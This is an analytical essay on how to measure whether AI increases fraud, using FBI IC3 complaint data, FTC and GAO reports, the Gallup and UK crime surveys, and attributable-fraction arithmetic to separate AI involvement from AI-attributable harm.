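# Measuring Whether AI Increases Fraud and Other Harms

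## What it means for AI to increase fraud

Fraud is deception for gain. *ScamGPT* (Swartz, Marwick and Larson, 2025) defines scams as fraud in which the deceived victim willingly sends money or shares personal information. Swindlers ran scams by telegraph and later by email. In the 2020s they also gained generative AI, which can write and translate fluent text, imitate voices and put one person's face on another in a video. Losses have risen over the same years. Americans reported a record $15.9 billion in losses to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, for 2025, 25% more than for 2024. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary series FRONTLINE, attributes the growth to advances in AI and cryptocurrency.

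AI may have increased fraud, but rising losses can't establish that it has. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), the losses Americans reported to the FTC from scams that begin with a text message rose from $86 million in 2020 to $131 million in 2021, $327 million in 2022, $373 million in 2023 and $470 million in 2024. The biggest jump came in 2022, but OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 30 of that year. AI could still account for some of the later growth, since losses might have levelled off or fallen without it.

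A single case raises the same difficulty. In December 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, sued the operators of an alleged scam run largely through WhatsApp. According to the SEC (2025), four "investment clubs" advertised on social media, drew people into group chats and won their trust with investment tips supposedly generated by AI. The clubs then steered members to three fake cryptocurrency trading platforms, Morocoin, Berge and Cirkor. When investors tried to withdraw their money, the operators demanded fees first. They took at least $14 million. The Record's *SEC sues crypto firms for defrauding investors out of $14 million* adds that many of the advertisements were deepfakes, AI-made videos of prominent financial professionals. One Morocoin investor sent seven wire transfers, totaling more than $1 million, to accounts in China and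 Hong Kong.

To tell whether AI caused that investor's loss, we would need to know whether the investor saw a deepfake, whether it affected the decision to invest, and what the operators would have done without AI. They might have used a photograph and an invented quotation instead, and the investor might have joined anyway. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if AI had been unavailable, and nobody can observe it directly.

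### The steps of a scam

It helps to take the scam apart, because AI does different work at different points and competes with different older tools.

Scammers first need targets. They find names and numbers in breached databases, on social media and through data brokers, as Georgetown Law describes. AI can sort this material and build a profile of each person, which helps most with a scam aimed at one rich victim or one company employee. It helps less with a mass scam like Morocoin, whose operators could advertise and wait for interested people to respond.

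Scammers often make first contact with a "wrong number" text, a fake delivery notice or an advertisement. A chatbot can remove the spelling mistakes that used to give such messages away and write a thousand variants of one greeting, but it does not send them. Scammers send them through bulk-texting services and "SIM farms" (racks of phone cards that send messages in bulk), which work equally well with text written by a person.

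Building trust with victims takes the most labour. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed insiders from Southeast Asian scam compounds. These are guarded sites where criminal syndicates force trafficked workers to court victims online and lead them into fake investments. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff only made contact and built trust. Workers in the compounds use chatbots to translate, polish the tone of drafts and compose replies from the chat history, and face-swapping software for short video calls. Before chatbots, they copied and pasted from scripts, and many still do.

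The next stage is payment. AI can help build a convincing trading site or a false invoice, but one trafficked worker told the researchers that a replica of a trading platform cost a little over $200 on a Chinese shopping site. The syndicates also hand the victim over to senior staff at this stage, because they don't trust novices, or so far AI, to handle the decisive conversation.

Finally, the offenders have to move the money through chains of bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. AI seems to help least with this step. Georgetown Law mentions AI-written payment instructions and fake receipts, which do more to persuade the victim than to launder the proceeds. If moving money is the *bottleneck*, the step that limits a scam's total yield, then faster and better messages will increase losses less than their quality suggests.

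### Involvement, attribution and net effect

Three quantities are easy to confuse. *AI-involved fraud* is fraud in which the offender used AI at any step, whether or not it affected the outcome. *AI-attributable fraud* is fraud, or the part of a loss, that would not have occurred without AI. The *net effect* is AI-attributable harm minus the harm AI prevents when victims, banks and platforms use it for defence.

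Suppose a country has 1,000 frauds in a year. Offenders used AI in 300 of them, and 60 of those 300 would not have happened without it. The other 240 would have gone ahead with a human-written script or an older translation program. AI involvement is then 30%, and the AI-attributable share is 6%.

The same numbers give the *marginal uplift*, which is the extra harm offenders cause with AI compared with the best tools they would otherwise have used. These offenders defrauded 300 people instead of 240, an uplift of 60 frauds, or 25%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides uplift for cyberattacks into three parts that also apply well to scams. An offender with AI may succeed with a larger share of targets (efficacy), reach more of them (volume), or go after richer and better-defended ones (target). Uplift of this last kind can raise losses without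 adding cases, so a count of frauds would miss it. If a victim lost $15,000 but would have lost $10,000 to a cruder version of the scam, $5,000 of the loss is attributable to AI.

AI can be involved in far more fraud than can be attributed to it. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported that their operations used ChatGPT daily, so AI may be involved in nearly all of the fraud those compounds commit. But the compounds were already stealing on a huge scale before they had ChatGPT, and insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than full automation would. A count of complaints that mention AI, such as the FBI's, measures AI's involvement at best.

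The net effect of AI is the 60 attributable frauds minus the frauds that AI prevented. If AI screening at banks and phone companies stopped 20 frauds that would otherwise have succeeded, the net effect is 40 more frauds. If it stopped 100, the net effect is 40 fewer, and a world without AI would have had 1,040 frauds instead of 1,000. Because nobody files a complaint about a fraud that did not happen, prevented frauds are at least as hard to count as attributable ones.

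Detecting a scam is also not enough to prevent it, because a warning saves money only if the victim heeds it. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to classify chat messages by which of seven stages of a romance scam they fit. In one example, the model classed a plea for money for a mother's hospital visit as "the sting". But Swartz and colleagues note that some romance-scam victims keep paying after friends or their bank have warned them.

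### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists call the share of cases that would disappear if a cause were removed the *attributable fraction*. *Population attributable fraction* (Mansournia and Altman, 2018) defines it as (O − E)/O, where O is the observed number of cases and E is the number expected without the exposure. The paper's example uses Richard Doll's figures of 11,189 observed lung cancer deaths and 1,875 expected without smoking in England and Wales around 1950, which give 83%. In the fraud example, O is 1,000 and E is 940, which gives 6%.

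E is a counterfactual number, so in practice researchers often work from an equivalent formula:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1)/RR

Here p is the share of cases that involved AI, and RR, the relative risk, is the risk of being defrauded with AI divided by the risk without it. (RR − 1)/RR is the share of AI-involved cases that AI added. In the example, p is 0.30 and RR is 300/240, or 1.25, so a fifth of the AI-involved cases are attributable to AI (0.25/1.25 = 0.20). This is the same 6% of all cases (0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06).

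Most public statistics on AI and fraud help estimate p, but the attributable fraction depends just as heavily on RR. If p is 0.30, the attributable fraction is 1.4% when RR is 1.05, 15% when RR is 2, and 24% when RR is 5. The fraction cannot exceed 30% however large RR is, so a sound estimate of p at least sets an upper limit.

RR is hard to estimate. Computing a risk requires knowing how many people offenders approached, with AI and without, and only the offenders could know that. Comparisons between offenders are also confounded. A syndicate with its own AI specialists probably also has better scripts, stricter training and better money launderers than a lone scammer with a phone, so comparing their success rates would attribute the effects of all these advantages to AI. Mansournia and Altman warn for this reason against putting an unadjusted RR into the formula. They also point out that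 the formula assumes that removing the exposure changes nothing else. But if a scam compound lost access to ChatGPT, its managers would presumably look for more workers who speak Portuguese.

The risk also has to be measured per person over a period, so that it includes the chance of being approached at all. Without AI, a gang might send 100,000 texts and deceive 100 people. With AI, it might send 200,000 and deceive 200. The success rate per text is the same in both cases, so an RR per text is 1 and the formula returns zero, although half of the 200 victims would not have been deceived without AI.

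Even a correct population attributable fraction is easy to misread. Levine (2007), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that the fractions for separate causes can add up to more than 100%. A loss that needed both a deepfake and a cryptocurrency wallet is fully attributable to each, so it makes little sense to ask how the blame for rising losses divides between AI and cryptocurrency. Levine also shows that a broader definition of exposure raises the fraction, provided the newly included cases carry some extra risk. Counting ordinary translation software as AI will therefore tend to increase the harm attributed to AI. Finally, Levine argues that the fraction has no clear meaning as preventable harm until someone specifies the intervention that would remove the cause. Blocking scammers from one company's chatbot would prevent fewer frauds than abolishing every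 language model.

AI may also have played a part in the remaining 240 cases, since a machine-written message could have deceived a victim whom a human-written one would have deceived a day later. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* treats the attributable fraction as a lower bound on the share of cases in which the cause played a part. A prosecutor may care about that larger share, but whether AI increases fraud depends on the excess.

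### Why the offender's tool is usually invisible

Even p is hard to obtain. Fortune describes the case of Simon, a widower who lost $800,000 to "Emily", a fictitious woman he met online. Simon tried to report the crime to the local police and the FBI, but nothing came of it. Reporters later used leaked documents and cryptocurrency wallet addresses to trace Emily to a compound in Myanmar, and showed Simon the fake profile and hundreds of pages of the chats. But a chat log contains only what the victim received, so it may not show whether a worker typed a given message, copied it from a script or pasted it from a chatbot.

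Scam messages are often a mix of human and AI writing. Workers write a rough draft, have ChatGPT rewrite it in the voice of a wealthy professional, and paste the result back. But human scripts could be just as smooth, since syndicates refined them over many victims, and the researchers had their own experimental chatbot add small typos and typing delays so that it would pass for a person. The presence or absence of mistakes is therefore weak evidence of whether a person or AI wrote a message.

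The remaining way to learn about the tools is from the offenders, whom investigators seldom reach. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators in romance-and-investment scams are ever caught. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* shows how much effort it takes to study these operations from the inside. The reporters drew on tens of thousands of leaked files, more than 200,000 internet connections from devices at four compounds, and interviews with three dozen current and former scammers. Such evidence is rich, but it comes from operations that had leaks or people who got out, and these may not be representative of other operations and scammers.

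### Marginal risk

The practice of asking how much risk AI adds, and compared with what, owes much to a dispute about open models, whose developers publish their weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) for anyone to download. Critics had listed crimes that such models could assist. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the relevant quantity was *marginal risk*, the additional risk to society compared with closed models, existing technology such as web search, or another stated baseline. An analyst using their six-step framework identifies the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, gives evidence of the risk that the models add, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

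Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. One of the six, on spear phishing (deceptive email tailored to its recipient), showed a clear threat but did not examine whether AI-written emails would get past email services' existing filters, which can catch phishing emails regardless of who or what wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it does not by itself demonstrate a marginal risk.

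*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) later applied the idea to language models in general. It first estimates a baseline risk without them, using historical rates, past cases and expert judgement, and then estimates how much risk they add. For fraud, such a baseline becomes outdated. Reported losses to text scams more than doubled in 2022, so 2021 losses are a poor guide to what 2026 losses would have been without AI.

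*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that if developers compare each new model only with the models already available, every release can look acceptable while total risk keeps growing. Five releases that each add 10% to the risk left by the one before would raise it by 61% in total. This seems to be a sound objection to the choice of baseline. A company deciding on one release may reasonably compare it with what scammers can already get, but measuring how much fraud AI has added requires a comparison with the tools scammers would have had without AI.

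### Tool, lure and displacement

The Morocoin case involved AI in two ways that are easy to conflate in statistics. The deepfake advertisements used AI as a tool. The "AI-generated" tips used *AI as lure*, meaning they attracted victims with a supposed AI product, which a scammer can do without using AI. The SEC calls the tips "supposedly AI-generated", and a person could have written all of them. Some scams use AI as both tool and lure at once. Swartz and colleagues describe a 2023 case in which deepfake videos of Elon Musk promoted a sham trading platform called Quantum AI.

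A scam that only advertises AI is not AI-involved fraud in the sense used here, though a victim who reports it may well mention AI. Without AI to advertise, the same scammers would probably have advertised something else. A few years earlier, the lure was the initial coin offering, a sale of newly created cryptocurrency, and most of those offerings also turned out to be scams. AI could still contribute to such fraud if public excitement about it makes people more willing to invest.

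That kind of substitution is called *displacement*, a change in the method, target or place of crime without a change in its total. Displacement is easiest to see when crime changes place. After the authorities destroyed much of the compound where Simon's scam originated, many of its operations moved elsewhere. DVB (2026), a Burmese news outlet, reported that satellite images showed at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar after a crackdown along the Thai border in late 2025.

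AI mostly shifts the method of fraud. In the example of 1,000 frauds, the country would have had 940 without AI. With AI, it has 700 frauds committed by the old methods and 300 committed using AI. Someone who tracked only the AI frauds would report 300 additional frauds, although 240 of them would have happened anyway by other methods. Targets can shift as well. Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to write fluent Portuguese, switches from American victims to Brazilian ones, and steals as much as before. Complaints would surge in Brazil and fall in the United States, and a study of either country alone would get AI's effect wrong.

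## Complaint databases

Most American figures on AI and fraud come from complaints that people chose to file. Three federal bodies collect many of these complaints: the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FTC through its Consumer Sentinel Network, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises banks and other financial companies. IC3 first counted complaints about AI in its report on 2025.

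### How a complaint becomes a statistic

People in any country can complain to IC3 if they believe a cybercrime has affected them, and they can also file for someone else. On the online form, complainants must say whether they sent or lost money. They can also list the transactions, give what they know about the offender and describe the incident in up to 3,500 characters. Most fields are optional, and the form has no question about AI. IC3 doesn't accept attachments, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so a victim can describe a deepfake video but can't submit it.

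The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* says that IC3's analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and assign each one a single crime type and an adjusted loss. A victim who remembers something later has to file a new complaint, so one fraud can be counted twice. The analysts remove duplicate losses as far as they can, so the loss totals are probably less prone to double counting than the number of complaints.

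Consumer Sentinel combines reports people make to the FTC online or by phone with reports from nearly 180 other sources, according to FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress. IC3 is one of those sources, so adding its total to Sentinel's would count many frauds twice. The FTC sorts the reports into 29 categories, none of them for AI, and does not verify them. Its loss totals include only reports of losses between $1 and $999,999, according to FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025). If the Morocoin investor who wired more than $1 million had reported the whole loss in one report, the total would have excluded it.

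The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about financial products. Consumers choose the product and the problem from menus, and the CFPB forwards the complaint to the company for a response. The CFPB can't forward complaints to scammers, so a scam tends to show up as a complaint about the victim's bank or payment app. The CFPB doesn't require consumers to state a loss and has no loss estimate for scams. Bagdoyan (2026) told Congress in *Consumer Protection* that the CFPB could identify only 3,210 complaints for 2023 that might concern scams on payment apps.

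### IC3's first AI figures

IC3 lists 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025, or 2.2% of the 1,008,597 complaints in all. Losses from these complaints were $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.877 billion total. The table shows the AI-related share of complaints and losses for each of the main crime types.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Share of type | AI-related losses | Share of type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
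| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence or romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | 1.8% | $18.8 million | 1.4% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing or spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
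| Copyright and counterfeit | 63 | 2.6% | $10.1 million | 37.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Non-payment or non-delivery | 609 | 1.1% | $3.7 million | 0.7% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Harassment or stalking | 763 | 3.5% | $1.4 million | 5.2% |
| All other types | 1,648 | – | $30.9 million | – |
| Not in the crime-type tables | 8,868 | – | $94.8 million | – |
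| Total | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses and explains most of why the average loss is higher for AI-related complaints than for all complaints. The averages are about $39,900 and $20,700, but with investment fraud removed from both groups they are about $14,500 and $13,100. The 38% for counterfeiting is based on 63 complaints, so one or two large claims may account for most of it.

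The FBI describes how criminals could use AI in four of these crimes. In business email compromise, where an offender poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money, a chatbot can write the email and a cloned voice can confirm it. Romance scammers use AI for profiles and scripts. The FBI groups these with "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing over $5 million to distress scams. In employment cases, the fraudster is often the applicant, who uses a fake voice in an online interview to get access to a company's network. In investment fraud, AI generates fake celebrity endorsements and thousands of differently worded conversations. People aged 60 or over filed 14% of AI-related complaints and reported 39% of the losses, close to their 37% share of IC3 losses overall.

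The figures contain two discrepancies. Each complaint should have one crime type, and analysts must select it before marking the complaint as AI-related, yet the tables by crime type omit 8,868 AI-related complaints. The AI section also lists 7,623 complaints involving both AI and cryptocurrency, while the cryptocurrency section lists 8,712. The FBI warns that its statistics are a snapshot and can change, so these two counts may come from different dates.

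### What a mention of AI measures

IC3 classifies a complaint as AI-related if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)." A complaint can therefore count even if the scammer did not use AI or the victim had no evidence that they did.

This allows *misclassification* in both directions. IC3 can record AI as absent when the scammer used it, or as present when the scammer did not. Victims who never noticed AI won't mention it, which may be why only 0.4% of phishing complaints are AI-related, even though writing fluent messages is what chatbots do best. A well-written fake email from a bank gives the victim little reason to bring up AI, unlike a video in which a celebrity's lips move out of time with the words.

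The opposite error comes largely from AI as lure, since the victim of a fake "AI trading bot" will almost certainly mention AI. Such offers are common enough that the FTC has sued or settled with several companies over false claims about AI. It sued one of them, Air AI, in August 2025 over its promises to small businesses about growth and earnings. Fake AI products seem most likely in investment fraud, which also accounts for most of the AI-related losses IC3 finds. The rule would even cover a complaint saying that a chatbot had helped expose the scam.

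A little algebra shows how much the two errors matter. Let p be the share of complaints in which the scammer really used AI, s the share of those that mention AI, and f the share of the remaining complaints that mention AI anyway. Then

AI-related share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

For investment fraud, the AI-related share is 6.0%. Suppose 10% of victims of AI-involved scams mention AI (s = 10%). If no other victims mention it (f = 0), p is 60%. If 3% of the other victims do, p falls to a little over 40%, and if 5% do, to about 20%. If 6% do, IC3 would have got the same figure even if no investment scammer used AI. The FBI does not estimate s or f, so its count is compatible with almost any level of AI involvement.

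The FBI compares the $632 million with total investment losses of over $8 billion and concludes that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. This is plausible, since scammers routinely used ChatGPT in the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied. But the comparison can't establish it, because the same gap would appear if most scammers had not used AI.

Press coverage went further. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, but a mention of AI in an unverified complaint doesn't confirm that it was used. SecureWorld's *FBI*, an article for security professionals, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". It probably is a floor for AI-involved losses reported to IC3, because IC3 probably missed more of these losses than it wrongly included. AI-attributable losses, however, could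 be far below $893 million.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, has scaled up IC3's figure to account for victims who never complain. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the group's estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, about seven times IC3's number. The group's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times IC3's total, so the group seems to have applied one multiplier to everything. That would carry the misclassification into the larger figure. The article also describes the $6.3 billion as added to the other losses, but IC3 already counts AI-related losses in its total.

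### Why counts rise without more fraud

IC3 has no AI figures for earlier years, so its 2025 count can't show growth. Later counts can be compared with it, but they could rise for several reasons unrelated to scammers' behavior.

The number of AI-related complaints depends on the number of frauds, the *reporting rate* (the share of victims who report to a given body) and the share of complaints that mention AI. If the reporting rate rises from 5% to 6% and the share mentioning AI rises from 10% to 15%, the count grows by 80% with no change in fraud. Publicity can raise both shares. In September 2025 the FBI and the American Bankers Association's foundation released an infographic on spotting deepfake scams, and a victim who has seen it is more likely to suspect a deepfake and mention it in a complaint. News stories about IC3's AI figures could raise next year's figures in the same way. Chatbots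 may also raise the reporting rate by making complaints easier to write.

The design of a complaint form also affects how many complaints are filed. On October 22, 2020, the FTC replaced its online form, cutting seven steps to two and letting people tell their story first. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) compares complaints just before and just after the change. Completed online complaints rose by 28% in the following month. The number of people arriving at the site did not change, and neither complaints by phone nor those to other bodies rose significantly, so the increase came from more people finishing the form. Reports of telemarketing and imposter scams grew most. The FTC changed its complaint categories at the same time, so Grosz and Raval had to train a language model to sort the old complaints into the new categories before comparing them. Complaints also became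 36% shorter, which leaves less text in which a victim might mention AI. If IC3 added a question about AI to its form, its count of AI-related complaints would probably jump immediately.

Sentinel's totals also depend on who supplies the reports. The FTC added 70 data sources in 2025, according to FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). By that autumn, 44 sources in 34 states were reporting toll scams, according to FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025). Reports of government imposters rose 40% that year, and the FTC partly attributes the rise to fake messages about overdue tolls in a notice reprinted as Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). Scammers may well have sent more of these messages, but some of the rise could come from the new sources.

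Some swings in IC3's own series are hard to explain by changes in crime. Phishing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 193,407 in 2024 and 191,561 in 2025, a drop of 36% over the two years. Over the same period, phishing complaints from people aged 60 or over rose almost seventeenfold, from 2,856 to 48,064, while complaints from everyone else, including people who gave no age, fell by about half. A change in who complained, how they filled in the form or how analysts coded the complaints seems more likely than scammers switching to older people on that scale. Anyone who treated the complaint counts as a measure of phishing would conclude that it fell by about a third as chatbots spread. Extortion complaints, by contrast, rose from 48,223 in 2023 to 86,415 in 2024.

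Such artefacts don't fully explain the rise in reported losses. According to the FTC, the number of fraud reports to Sentinel was stable in 2024, but reported losses rose 25%, and the share of reports with a loss rose from 27% to 38%. Publicity or an easier form should mostly increase the number of reports, and Grosz and Raval found no change in the share with a loss after the redesign. The FTC attributes the growth in losses since 2020 largely to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. This pattern looks more like a real increase in harm, though people with large losses may instead have become more willing to report them. Neither explanation is evidence about whether AI contributed.

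### No agreed total

Even if every AI-involved scam were counted, the United States has no total number of scams to compare that count with. *Consumer Protection* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the government had no common definition of a scam, no estimate of how many scams occur or how much they cost, and no overall strategy against them. When the GAO asked the FBI for a scam total, the FBI had to compile one specially, and it came to about 589,000 complaints and $10.55 billion in losses for 2023. Bagdoyan, a GAO director, explained in March 2026 that the form used by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) had no field for complainants to indicate a scam.

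The GAO made 16 recommendations to the FBI, the FTC and the CFPB. It wanted the FBI to lead a national strategy. It wanted all three agencies to agree on a definition of scams, collect data in compatible ways, estimate how many scam complaints each receives and produce a single national estimate that allows for unreported scams. It also wanted them to measure whether their anti-scam training works. As of July 2026, the GAO still listed all 16 recommendations as open.

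The FBI agreed to lead a strategy, then paused the work to respond to a March 2026 executive order on cybercrime. It objected to the national estimate, saying this would divert resources from law enforcement, and suggested that an agency with a statistical or consumer protection mandate, such as the FTC, was better placed to lead. It is waiting for Congress to pass legislation on scams before it acts on a common definition. The FTC replied that it has used "scam" and "fraud" interchangeably for decades, and that a definition developed by the Federal Reserve doesn't fit its legal duties. It also cited its own estimate of $158.3 billion in consumer fraud losses for 2023, but the GAO answered that this covers fraud in general. The CFPB said that it would watch what the FBI and FTC did before deciding whether to act, and that it needed agreed definitions first.

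IC3 has since begun publishing a total for "cyber-enabled fraud", which came to 452,868 complaints and $17.7 billion in 2025. The GAO considers this total useful but not an estimate of scams. For better data, the GAO proposes consistently collecting the type of scam, the amount lost and the method of payment. Its 16 recommendations do not include having an agency record whether the scammer used AI.

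## Surveys of victims

Complaint databases leave out victims who never complain. Surveys can reach them because researchers choose whom to ask. In a *probability survey*, researchers select people at random from nearly the whole population, so a victim who told nobody is as likely to be selected as one who called the FBI. If 50 of 1,000 respondents lost money to a scam, the researchers estimate that about 5% of the population did.

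### The national crime surveys

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the Crime Survey for England and Wales. Interviewers visit households and ask people aged 16 or over about crimes they experienced in the past year, including crimes they never reported. The survey estimated that there were 4.5 million fraud incidents in the year to June 2026, nearly half of its headline crime total. This was 11% more than a year earlier and 34% more than in the year to March 2017, when the fraud series began. Over the same year, the national reporting service, Report Fraud, received 348,944 reports directly, or about one for every 13 incidents estimated by the survey. The ratio is rough because the survey leaves out businesses, tourists and people in places such as care homes.

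The survey tracks trends better than complaints do. Direct reports to Report Fraud rose 15% in the year, but some of that rise came from improvements to the reporting system, which can't affect what people tell an interviewer at home. The survey's main weakness is that many people decline to take part. ONS gives a preliminary response rate of 48% for the year to March 2026.

The ONS bulletin has no figure for fraud involving AI. The latest increase came from bank and credit account fraud, which rose 13% to 2.8 million incidents. This category includes cloned cards and other misuse of payment details, which may not involve any conversation that a chatbot could improve.

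The United States has run its Supplemental Fraud Survey only once. From October to December 2017, the Census Bureau interviewed roughly 51,200 adults, in person or by phone, about seven types of fraud over the previous 12 months. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) estimates that 1.25% of adults, or 3.0 million people, were victims and that they lost $3.2 billion. The mean loss was $1,090 and the median $200. These figures exclude people who got their money back. The estimated number of victims ranges from 1.9 million to 3.9 million, depending on the definition of fraud.

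The Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) page for the *Supplemental Fraud Survey (SFS)* still lists 2017 as the latest year with data, so the survey can't show whether fraud rose after ChatGPT appeared. The 2017 questionnaire also didn't ask how the offender carried out the fraud. *Testing Questions to Measure Cybercrimes on Three Supplements* (Cantor, Giambo and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of new questions for BJS. The fraud additions it lists cover how the victim first came across the scheme and whether cryptocurrency was involved, but not AI.

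Even a survey of this size finds very few victims of some frauds. Morgan's estimate of 36,010 investment fraud victims is based on ten or fewer respondents. Investment fraud makes up most of the AI-related losses in IC3's complaints, so a survey would have to be much larger to produce useful estimates of those losses.

### The Gallup survey

The most detailed recent American figures come from *United States of Scams*, which Gallup produced with the Stop Scams Alliance and published in June 2026. The funders were JPMorganChase, the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, the American Bankers Association Foundation, AT&T, Checkr.org, Feedzai, Match Group, Meta, Navy Federal Credit Union, Netcraft, Somos and an industry working group against messaging abuse. Some of them sell fraud detection and may benefit from a high estimate, while others, such as banks and Meta, face pressure to prevent or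 repay losses and might prefer a low one. Gallup states that the findings are its own.

In January and February 2026, Gallup surveyed 5,173 adults from a standing panel that it recruits mostly by calling random phone numbers. Those who had given an email address answered online, and the rest answered by post. Gallup weighted the answers to match the population by gender, age, race, ethnicity and education. It defined a scam as being deceived into losing money, and told respondents to leave out identity theft and card fraud unless someone had personally tricked them.

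Six percent of respondents said they had been scammed in 2025, and another 4% said someone else in their household had. These two groups, 472 respondents, described the scam that cost their household the most that year. The median loss was $500 and the mean was $5,578.

Households reported 79% of the scams to at least one organization, usually a bank (55%) or a payment app (25%). They reported only 13% to the FTC or federal law enforcement. When victims hadn't reported a scam to anyone, 75% of respondents said one factor was that the victim didn't expect to get the money back, and 58% said one was that the victim wasn't sure where to report it.

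The federal reporting rate rises with the size of the loss, from 3% for losses under $125 to 11% for losses from $125 to $1,999 and 20% for losses of $2,000 or more. These percentages are uncertain because only 59 respondents described a scam that someone had reported to these agencies. But Morgan found a similar pattern in 2017. The 14% of victims who went to the police had lost $3,440 on average, compared with $700 for the others. They accounted for 45% of the money lost.

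People with larger losses are more likely to report, so dividing reported losses by the share of victims who report overstates the total. Dividing the $15.9 billion in losses reported to the FTC for 2025 by 13% would give $122 billion, nearly twice Gallup's own estimate of $68 billion. For the same reason, complaints would rise if AI increased the average loss per scam without making scams more common.

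### What a victim can know about AI

When Gallup asked, "Did the scam include any of the following?" and listed several features, respondents said yes to AI or a deepfake for 12% of the scams. Gallup cautions that it left this judgement to respondents and that AI may be difficult to detect. The 12% is only about 57 of 472 people, so sampling error alone makes anything from roughly 9% to 15% plausible.

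The figure is much higher than IC3's 2.2%, which is partly to be expected, because Gallup asked about AI and IC3's form does not.

Victims can usually say how a scam began, whom the scammer claimed to be, how they paid and how much they lost. They may later learn that a celebrity video they saw was fake. But they rarely know whether a chatbot wrote the messages or software picked them as a target, and they often don't know even simpler things about what the offender did. Cantor and colleagues cite a BJS finding that only 21.2% of identity theft victims knew how the thief had obtained their information.

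Victims may wrongly conclude that a scammer used AI. For example, someone who learns that a caller was not really their grandson may assume that the scammer cloned his voice. But Morgan estimates from the 2017 survey that 45,440 Americans lost money to someone posing as a family member, before voice cloning was cheap and widely available. That estimate rests on only about ten respondents, but it shows that the scam worked without AI.

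The question's wording adds to the uncertainty, since a scam that "included" AI could be one that used AI only as a lure. About four in ten respondents were describing a scam against someone else in their household, and they probably knew less about it than the victim did. The true share of AI-involved scams could be well above or below 12%.

Commercial polls suggest much wider exposure to AI scams. Truecaller, which makes an app that identifies and blocks unwanted calls, polled 1,614 American adults with the survey company Centiment. Lindberg (2026), in *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks*, presents the results as confirmation that AI-powered scams are now "an everyday reality". Polls about exposure, such as whether people have received a call with a cloned voice, can produce far higher numbers than Gallup's without contradicting them, because they count attempts rather than losses.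 In Gallup's survey, 10% of adults had a household loss in 2025 and 12% of those losses supposedly involved AI, so only about 1.2% of adults reported a household loss involving AI. But 41% said that scammers tried to reach them at least once a day. People who hang up after a few seconds are also even less likely than victims to be able to tell a cloned voice from a stranger's.

Small changes in wording can affect survey results even when the question isn't about AI. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about 3 in 10 adults said they had lost money or personal information to a scam. Gallup asked only about money and got 24%.

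### When few people are victims

Some people who were not scammed will say they were. They may count a bad purchase as a scam, report a scam from an earlier year, or tick the wrong box. Even a low rate of these errors can greatly inflate the estimated number of victims, because non-victims far outnumber victims.

Suppose that 5% of adults were really scammed and all of them say so, but 1% of the others wrongly say yes too. Of 10,000 respondents, 500 are real victims and 95 are false ones (1% of 9,500). The survey then gives a rate of 5.95% instead of 5%, and nearly a sixth of the reported victims are false. For rarer frauds, the same error rate does more damage:

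| True share of victims | Real victims per 10,000 | False victims per 10,000 | False share of reported victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 95 | 16% |
| 1.25% | 125 | 99 | 44% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 100 | 67% |

Errors in the other direction have less effect unless they are common. In the first row, 19% of real victims would have to deny or forget the scam to cancel out the false reports. That could happen, since many victims are ashamed. The same arithmetic underlies a long dispute over surveys of defensive gun use.

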